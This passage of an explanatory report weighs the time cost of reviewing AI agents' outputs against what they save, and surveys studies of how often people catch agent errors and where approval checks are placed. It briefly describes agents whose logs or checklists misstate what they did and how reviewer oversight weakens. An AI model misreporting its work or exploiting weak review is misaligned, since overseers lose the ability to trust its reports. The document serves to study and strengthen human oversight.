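The 70% figure is therefore a poor pass mark for an agent, but it does give good reason to doubt that some help is always better than none. A team can find its own break-even point by recording how long engineers spend on the agent's right and wrong leads, and comparing this with the time they spend on similar incidents without the agent.

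## When checking and repair cost more than the output saves

An agent can waste people's time with wrong leads. Someone also has to read each output, check it and repair what is wrong, and this can take longer than doing the work without the agent.

### The break-even rule

An agent's output saves time if

review time + expected repair time + expected time lost to wrong leads < time to do the work unaided

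Review time is what a person spends reading and checking the output, whether or not it turns out to be right. Repair time covers everything still needed to finish the job, from correcting one figure to starting again. The calculation uses averages for repair time and time lost to wrong leads because nobody knows in advance which outputs will be wrong.

Errors that escape review also cause losses, so the full rule adds the expected loss to the left-hand side, in the same unit. If an engineer's time costs $2 a minute, an expected loss of $20 per output is equivalent to 10 minutes. People also make mistakes when they work unaided, so the rule includes only the loss beyond what those mistakes would cause.

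The rule measures the time people spend working, which can differ considerably from elapsed time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once, which makes time per task harder to measure. An engineer who does something else while the agent runs loses little working time by waiting. During an outage, though, waiting prolongs the harm. Ghosh and colleagues report that the slowest 5% of Diviner's completed investigations took at least 24 minutes.

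### A ledger for 100 outputs

In this example, which uses invented times, an engineer needs 60 minutes to deal with a fault unaided and 5 minutes to review an agent's report. If the report gives the exact cause, the engineer needs another 10 minutes to confirm it and apply the fix. If it gives only a useful direction, the engineer needs another 35 minutes. If it is no help, the engineer still needs the full 60 minutes, plus m minutes lost to following the wrong lead.

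| Result | Outputs | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cause | 45 | 15 | 675 |
| Direction only | 15 | 40 | 600 |
| No help | 40 | 65 + m | 2,600 + 40m |
| All outputs | 100 | 38.75 + 0.4m on average | 3,875 + 40m |

The average time per fault stays below 60 minutes as long as m, the number of minutes each unhelpful report wastes, is below about 53. The agent saves about 13 minutes per fault if m is 20, but adds almost 9 minutes if m is 75. An expected loss of 10 minutes per output would lower the break-even value of m from 53 to 28.

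The direction-only reports save an average of 3.75 minutes across all 100 outputs (15 × 25 minutes ÷ 100), compared with reports that are no help but waste no further time. If those 15 reports had misled the engineer like the other 40, the agent would have stopped saving time once m reached 32 minutes. Because they contain partial findings instead, the team can lose considerably more time to each wrong lead before the agent stops saving time overall.

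The 45/15/40 split is based on Diviner's overall rates and assumes that every exact answer also counts as a useful direction. Results for a single kind of fault can be much worse. With Diviner's rates for experiment rollouts, its weakest category, the break-even value of m is only 16 minutes. A team could reasonably use the same agent for hardware faults but not for experiment rollout faults.

### How much checking is worth paying for

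The ledger fixes review at 5 minutes, but in practice people choose how carefully to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst seems to save more time but leaves both errors for whoever uses the brief.

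Lijo, an independent researcher, also works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose that an error takes κ minutes on average to find, R minutes to repair, and c minutes to deal with if it escapes. If the chance that the output still contains an undetected error is ε, another minute of checking has a chance of about ε ÷ κ of finding it, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth continuing until ε falls to

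κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, so checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 0.85%. By this reasoning, it is worth spending about 12 minutes checking an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute checking one that is wrong 1% of the time.

Errors escape equally often with both agents, because the person stops checking at the same level of remaining risk. A better agent makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so good that checking isn't worthwhile at all. Making errors easier to find improves accuracy as well. If the checkout agent linked to evidence such as the credential's expiry date, and this cut the time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1, the stopping point would fall to 0.17%.

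This theoretical model assumes that people know how often the agent is wrong. Finding that out takes a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, a team would need to check 352 outputs in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to skip checking. Guessing instead is risky. If the agent is wrong more than 8.5% of the time and a person believes it is ten times more reliable than it is, that person saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted.

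In an earlier experiment with consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without it took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. Lijo divides the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in wrong answers and gets 47 minutes. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took without it.

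Too much checking can also cancel the benefit. In a small test by Lijo, a cheap model drafted 20 financial briefs and a stronger model reviewed them. The reviewer checked every line and found nothing to correct. This process cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

### Reviewing and redoing professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives time estimates for longer tasks. It collected tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and had experts compare models' work with that of human professionals without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, and a review took 109 minutes.

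They then estimated how long the work would take if an expert reviewed the model's deliverable and redid the whole task whenever it fell short:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × unaided time

Here w is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's version. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. In a second estimate, the expert asks the model again and reviews again until a deliverable is good enough. The table gives the speed relative to unaided work.

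| Model | Win rate | No review or repair | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced its drafts fastest, but using it would have made the experts slower. A model has to win about 28% of the time to break even on time, because 109 minutes of review plus a few minutes of model time is 28% of the 404 minutes an expert takes to do the task unaided. For GPT-5, the estimated cost saving was slightly larger than the time saving, at 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

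The most important assumption is that nothing in a losing deliverable can be saved, and even a tie counts as a loss. But when other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often found them acceptable but subpar, and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only that 29%, the work would take about 185 minutes and be 2.2 times as fast as unaided work, but they would accept some deliverables that were worse than a professional's.

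Lijo makes no assumption about how long it takes to repair a losing deliverable. If repair could take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, the speed-up with GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Even a perfect model could not raise it above about 3.7 times unless review took less time, because an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the output and 404 minutes doing the work from scratch. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5, so review probably makes up a larger share of the remaining time now.

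Patwardhan and colleagues took their review time from experts who were grading a task for the first time, and who were comparing deliverables rather than checking one before use. The 404 minutes are the professionals' own estimates, which other experts validated. The calculation makes the model look worse than it is because it ignores the review that human work normally gets and the likelihood that experts will write better requests and review faster with practice.

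The saving of 44 minutes per task looks better than it should because it leaves out losses from catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were rated catastrophic, or roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed a quarter of these, an average loss equal to 160 hours of work for each one missed would cancel the time saved. A wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent recommendation, two of the paper's examples of a catastrophe, could easily cause a larger loss.

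### Code that passes its tests but needs repair

GDPval assumes a repair time, whereas METR tried to estimate one. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the tests written by the original human developers in 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) by hand. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to use.

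One of the four that passed still had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR's staff estimated that repairs would take an average of 42 minutes per pull request across all 15, and 26 minutes for the four that passed. The same tasks had taken the projects' own developers about 78 minutes.

Under the break-even rule, a developer could spend up to 36 minutes reviewing an average pull request from this agent and still save time, or up to 52 minutes if it passed the tests. Code that was unusable as delivered may therefore still have been worth having. The estimates are very rough because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without carrying out the repairs. Both projects have strict standards for documentation and testing, so the same code would need less repair in a team that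 doesn't care about either.

METR's later and larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used the people who normally make these decisions. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

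Some rejections concerned only style or project conventions, so METR also tried counting a change as good enough if the maintainer judged it to be more than 80% of the way to acceptance. This barely affected the results, so many of the rejected changes probably needed more than minor fixes. The agents had only one attempt, however, and a comment from the maintainer might have let some of them fix the problem. Writing that comment and reading the second version would also take the maintainer's time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may need less of that time.

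### More output for the same reviewers

Even if each output passes the break-even rule, an agent can produce more of them than its reviewers have time to check. Suppose a security team has ten hours a week to review its agent's reports and each report takes 5 minutes, so the team can check 120. If the agent produces 240 a week, the team has to halve the time it spends on each report or leave half of them unread.

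A software company ran into this problem after its chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. In the paper's main estimate, AI accounts for a 1.46-fold rise, and company-wide trends account for the rest.

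The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
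| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The total number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no person reviewed also rose about threefold, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, if both increases are measured from the same starting period.

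It is less clear what the company lost. He et al. found that the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews had cost more than they saved, in which case dropping them was sensible. But reversals include only mistakes that someone noticed and decided to undo. The results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline, because the study did not measure service incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain.

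The reviews that remained also took longer. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found instead that, in its sample, changes written by agents were merged faster on average than those written by people. It suggests that agents may get narrower tasks, which would explain why the difference reverses once size and author are held constant. Changes from four of the five agents it studied still drew more comments than human ones.

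The decline in human review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen. The rate also fell for changes with no detected AI use, so reviewers seem to have paid less attention to all changes. But fewer comments could also mean that there was less to criticise.

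### Repair work passed on to colleagues

Reviewers at a software company know that checking is part of their job, but in an office the repair may fall to a colleague who receives a finished-looking report and discovers halfway through that it makes no sense. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task.

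BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports on an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in September 2025. Of these workers, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of all the work they received was workslop. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, most of it came from colleagues at the same level, but 18% went up to managers and 16% came down from them.

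The two hours overstate the time lost to AI, because people also have to sort out bad work that colleagues produce by hand. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that poor memos and slides are much older than chatbots. BetterUp's Liebscher makes a more useful comparison in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, saying that an incident took about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI.

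That difference matters for the survey's best-known figure, a cost of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* calculates it by assigning a cost of $186 a month to each of the 40% of employees affected. If only the extra 20 minutes of each incident counted, the figure would be closer to $1.5 million. Even that figure leaves out the time the senders saved and all the AI-assisted work that caused no trouble, so it is not a net cost.

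The evidence is also weak because it is self-reported. Respondents had to remember how long each incident took and judge whether a colleague had used AI, and someone annoyed by a bad report may overestimate both the time and the likelihood that AI was involved. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The survey still gives reason to believe that many workers have had this experience, and 53% of respondents admitted to sending such work themselves at least some of the time.

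To apply the break-even rule, a team has to add up the time of everyone who handles the output. Suppose an agent's summary of an incident saves the on-call engineer 30 minutes of writing. If four people on the next shift each spend 10 minutes working out what the summary left unclear, the team has lost 10 minutes, although the engineer will report that the agent saved half an hour.

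## How well people find the errors in agent outputs

Review is worthwhile only if reviewers find the mistakes. The share of errors they catch, called the detection rate, ranges from about a third to almost nine-tenths in published results for AI outputs. To judge a reviewer, a team also has to count how many correct outputs that person rejects, because someone who rejects every output catches every error.

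### Noticing, diagnosing and correcting

A reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose what it is and correct it. In the checkout incident, the engineer has to doubt that the deployment caused the failures, find the expired credential and renew it. Noticing alone is still useful, because an engineer who doubts the agent's explanation can hold off on the rollback.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached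 the correct answer.

People often overlook an error because the agent's own account hides it. When one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, the agent's log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. It usually missed some because it did not scroll down far enough, but the list looked complete.

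Some people notice a warning sign but don't follow it up. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

A reviewer needs to know the right answer to correct an error. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, but they disagreed about whether to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price. Two others realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. They asked for resident prices, which the agent struggled to provide.

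### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. Complacency, or loss of vigilance, is a related problem in which people pay less attention to a system because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). An engineer with automation bias may read the agent's claim about the deployment carefully and still accept it too easily, while a complacent engineer may hardly read it.

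People find it especially hard to stay vigilant when errors are rare. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that as industrial automation takes over more of the work, operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. An engineer who has watched an agent diagnose fifty incidents correctly has missed the practice of diagnosing them and has little reason to doubt the next report.

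Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. Once the engineer has read that the deployment is to blame, evidence that fits this explanation may seem more convincing than it should.

Less checking is not always a sign of bias, though, because by Lijo's calculation an agent that is rarely wrong needs less of it.

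### Three small studies of people checking an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Among completed attempts, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium comparisons. These are joint failures of the person and the agent rather than detection rates, because they include both errors the person overlooked and errors the person noticed but could not fix.

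The second study, which included eight people from the first, tested three ways to summarise the agent's work: a flowchart of its actions, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged three finished outputs with each type of summary, two of them wrong. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong outputs with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. For some tasks, "insufficient information" counted as a correct judgment. Each type of summary was used for different tasks, so the checklist may have scored highest because its tasks were easier.

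The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps, as it would for the checkout agent, but not whether the agent carried out each step properly.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's full record and compared this new display with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each. The table gives the main results. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

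| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time, all outputs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Average time when the person found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when the person missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when the person accepted a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

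Participants made 48 judgments with each display, so the rise from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgments. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display, but rejected two correct outputs with the original display and none with the new one. The new display helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but didn't help them find more errors.

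The change in confidence could make wrong approvals harder to catch. With the original display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a correct one, so a team could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence would no longer help a team choose which approvals to recheck.

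The checklist may have caused this. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green check mark. They suggest these marks may have raised confidence. The checkout report would have the same problem if it showed a green mark beside "cause identified".

Samples this small can reveal a problem and suggest reasons for it, but they can't establish how common it is. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people's judgments moderately worse or much better. The interval for the effect on the time taken to find errors includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it. Each person made several of the 24 judgments of wrong outputs, so the judgments weren't independent. Even if they had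 been, catching 13 of the errors would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 72%.

The setting probably also made participants more alert than they would be at work. The researchers asked them to decide whether each output was correct, and half the outputs were wrong. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they would not do this in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

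### Physicians checking drafted messages

Physicians did worse in a simulation closer to their normal work. Biro and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed each error before they "sent" the reply.

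On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Only one physician dealt with all four, so the other 19 each sent at least one reply that still contained an error. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. A satisfaction survey would have misled a team that used it to judge whether its reviewers were catching mistakes.

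The study measured whether physicians corrected the errors, so it doesn't show how many they noticed and left alone. The absence of real patients may have made the physicians less careful, but knowing that researchers would examine their edits may have made them more careful. Twenty people and four errors are too few to give a reliable detection rate for medicine. But carelessness by one or two people doesn't easily explain the result, since most participants missed every one of the four errors.

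Errors were also more frequent in the simulation than dangerous errors may be in practice. In an earlier test of GPT-4 by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 7.1% of drafts could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% could have put the patient at risk of death. The risk most often came from a draft that failed to tell the patient to seek care urgently. A physician who saw a dangerous draft only once in 14 messages might be less vigilant than one who saw an error in more than a fifth of them.

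A missing warning is hard to catch because nothing in the text looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that reviewers have to recognise that something is absent instead of correcting existing text. The draft may also influence what a physician thinks to add. In the Mass General Brigham test, replies that physicians edited were closer in length and content to the AI drafts than to replies physicians wrote themselves.

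Review can work much better than this. *For the record* also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that reviewers can compare a transcript with what the speaker said. Speech recognition also tends to produce words that make no sense in context, while a language model's mistakes usually read well. Reviewers of an agent's output are in a position more like the physicians' unless the output links each claim to something they can compare it with.

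### Asking for evidence instead of a verdict

The physicians received finished replies to approve or change, but many security analysts ask AI for help with the evidence and reach the verdict themselves. The security company eSentire and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, followed 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of AI tools for screening security alerts, the largest group of queries (31%) was about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and another 22% were about writing and editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an agent built for a team of security analysts, reports that the analysts in the same study used the model for help with interpreting technical data or wording a message, and kept the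 decision for themselves.

This way of working makes errors easier to find. Suppose an alert shows that someone ran an unfamiliar command on an accountant's laptop. If the analyst asks what the command does, they can compare the explanation with the command itself and with what happened on the laptop afterwards. If they ask whether it is an attack and the answer is no, there may be nothing to compare. Having to reach the verdict also makes the analyst think about the case, which should reduce anchoring.

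But a false explanation can still lead to a wrong verdict. An analyst who wrongly believes that the command only installs updates will close the alert, and may be more confident in the decision because they made it themselves. The study can't show how often this happened, because its query records contain what analysts asked for but not which wrong answers they believed. It also covered only one organisation and a chat model that answered questions, whereas an agent may investigate the alert and present a conclusion without being asked for one.

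Other security staff also seem cautious about language models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports on 25 practitioners. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat information, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Their main concern was that people would rely on the models too much.

Even the reports that agents write need checking. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts wrote together with the model took less effort and were more readable and consistent. An analyst who helps write a summary already knows the incident, so they are better placed to notice a missing detail than a colleague who reads the finished version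 on the next shift.

### Whether people and AI do better together

It seems obvious that a person who checks an AI system's work must improve the result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested that assumption with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the result as worse than either alone, which would be a much stronger claim.)

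If a person judges 70% of cases correctly, an AI system judges 80% correctly, and together they reach 76%, the combination is better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. It is worse than the system because the person rejects too many of its correct answers and corrects too few of its wrong ones. The relevant baseline is 70% for an operator deciding whether to give analysts an AI tool, and 80% for one deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system that already works alone.

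The meta-analysis is a weaker guide to agents. It appeared in 2024, so it could have included few if any experiments with systems like the current ones. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people supervising conventional AI mostly judged a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score. An agent's reviewer faces a long record of steps and may be able to redirect the agent or take over. Some studies reviewed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people and agents together did better than agents alone, despite frequent misunderstandings.

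Average accuracy also counts every error equally, so it gives little credit to a reviewer who wrongly delays 20 harmless actions but stops one deletion of customer records. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test whether review helps before paying for it, but it doesn't show that review is useless for a particular task.

### How developers review agents' code

In most of the controlled experiments, people judge a single output. At work, people have many outputs and limited time, so they look for shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched an agent while it worked.

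Many people treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading code, but the agent may not have followed the plan, even if the plan was sound. The participants who accepted wrong answers from Magentic-UI because the process looked reasonable made a similar mistake.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. Some recognised that this depends on how good the tests are. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many changes that had passed automated tests. If the agent also writes the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding as the code.

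A quicker method was to look for anything odd while skimming the summary, the function names or the agent's explanation. This can reveal an unnecessary function or a missing file, but probably not an error like the doubled salaries in the payroll model.

The riskiest shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar work. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Reading every line therefore doesn't guarantee a competent review. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. But two agents could easily make the same mistake, such as blaming the deployment for the checkout failure.

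Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything that agents produce. The developers sensibly adjusted their effort to the stakes. One approved every line of code going into a larger system, and another let agents run freely on prototypes. But when reviewers trust agents in areas they don't know well, they check less, however much is at stake.

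The interviews don't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Small tasks are easier to review afterwards, which may be why the developers saw little need to watch the agents at work. With longer tasks, someone who reviews only at the end may not find out for hours that the agent misread the request.

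### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents gradually weaken people's ability to supervise them. Agents produce more than a person can read, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to the requests. People also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill needed to find mistakes, and new staff may never acquire it.

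The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to the systems' outputs. If tired reviewers approve confident reports that are easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as signs of quality, training will produce more such reports. Those reports are easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals would be an even less reliable sign of quality.

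The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other settings. It includes self-reports from developers and a study of brain activity in people who used language models to write essays. None of this shows directly that a reviewer's detection rate falls after months of supervising an agent. The paper also draws on the developer interviews and shares an author with that study, so the two don't support the conclusion independently.

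Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents change too fast for people to keep up. The interviews offer some support for both sides. One developer had learned which things the agent usually gets wrong and which it almost always gets right, but that knowledge can go out of date as soon as the company switches to a new model.

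Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools can help but won't solve the problem, because explanations can themselves mislead and no display can cure fatigue after hours of approvals. The results for Magentic-UI's new display fit this argument, since people found errors sooner but didn't find more of them. However, that study tested only one design with 12 people, so it can't rule out that a better design would help people find more. The review of speech recognition also suggests that people can catch most errors when they have something reliable to compare an output with.

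Finally, critics might say that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that supervision won't be necessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that people's approval is a poor measure of whether they have supervised well. A more modest objection, that review becomes a poor use of time once agents' errors are rare enough, is harder to answer.

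### Fewer errors and weaker review

Suppose a team replaces its agent with a better one, and its reviewers become less vigilant because they see fewer mistakes.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 3 |
| Errors that escape | 20 | 7 |
| Outputs reviewed for each error caught | 33 | 333 |

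Review has become half as effective, yet only seven errors escape instead of 20. Even if the team stopped reviewing, ten would escape, half as many as before. An operation can therefore become safer while its detection rate falls, as long as the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones. If each escaped error now does about three times as much harm, the seven cause more damage than the 20 did.

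The team now has to read 1,000 outputs to catch three errors. At 5 minutes each, that is about 28 hours of work per error caught. This may be reasonable if the errors are wrong refunds of $2,000, but it is clearly a waste if they are clumsy sentences.

A drop in the number of corrections is not, on its own, evidence that an agent has improved. In practice, the team doesn't see most of the table. It knows that its reviewers used to catch 30 errors and now catch three, but it doesn't see the errors they miss until those errors do damage. The reviewers would also catch three errors if the new agent were no better than the old one and their detection rate had fallen to 6%, but then 47 errors would escape.

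Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The team knows how many errors it planted, so it can calculate the share that reviewers catch. The results can also suggest why reviewers are missing more errors. If reviewers used to catch 60% of a certain kind of planted error and now catch 30%, they are probably paying less attention, and breaks and regular practice without the agent might help. If they still catch 60% of the planted errors but few of the agent's own, the agent's remaining mistakes are probably harder to see, and the team needs better evidence in the output or a reviewer who knows the subject better.

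Planting errors may also make reviewers more vigilant. If the team adds 40 to the new agent's ten, its reviewers will again encounter 50 errors per 1,000 outputs. If their detection rate returned to 60%, they would miss four of the agent's own errors instead of seven. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including omissions, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Someone also has to remove any that reviewers miss before the output reaches a customer or a live system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who expect this may start rejecting sound outputs to protect themselves, so the team should also track those rejections.

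## Where human approval and review are placed

Reviewers miss many errors, and they miss more as the number of outputs grows. A team therefore has to decide which points in an agent's work a person should check. A person can approve an action before it takes effect or review it afterwards, and can check every case or only some.

### Five designs

Most arrangements combine some of five designs. With approval of every action, a person accepts or refuses each step that could change something before the agent takes it. With approval of a plan, a person agrees to the intended steps once, and the agent carries them out. With escalation of exceptions, the agent handles ordinary cases and passes a case to a person when a rule, a low confidence score or a failed attempt marks it as unusual. With an audit, a person checks a random sample of finished outputs. With live monitoring, a person watches the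 agent at work and can stop it.

| Design | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss | What it demands of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | One wrong detail, such as the wrong credential's identifier | Harm that builds up over several steps | A fresh decision at every step, with the whole task in mind |
| Approval of a plan | A harmful recommendation | Slips in carrying out the plan | Enough knowledge to judge an approach before there are results |
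| Escalation of exceptions | Marked gaps and visible failures | Confident mistakes | Skill with the hardest cases and time to take over |
| Audit of a sample | Frequent errors, including confident ones | Rare errors, and harm already done | Careful checking against independent evidence |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | Work that visibly goes off course | Fast actions, and wrong results reached by normal-looking steps | Sustained attention and the authority to stop the agent |

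None of these designs reliably catches the mistake in the original checkout diagnosis in time. The rollback looks reasonable both as a plan and as a single action, the agent's confidence is too high to trigger escalation, and someone watching would see nothing odd. An audit could find the mistake, but only after the incident.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks about an irreversible action after taking it, the person is notified but has no control over it.

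Commercial products mix the designs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who may change the details of an action as well as accept or refuse it.

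### Approving every action

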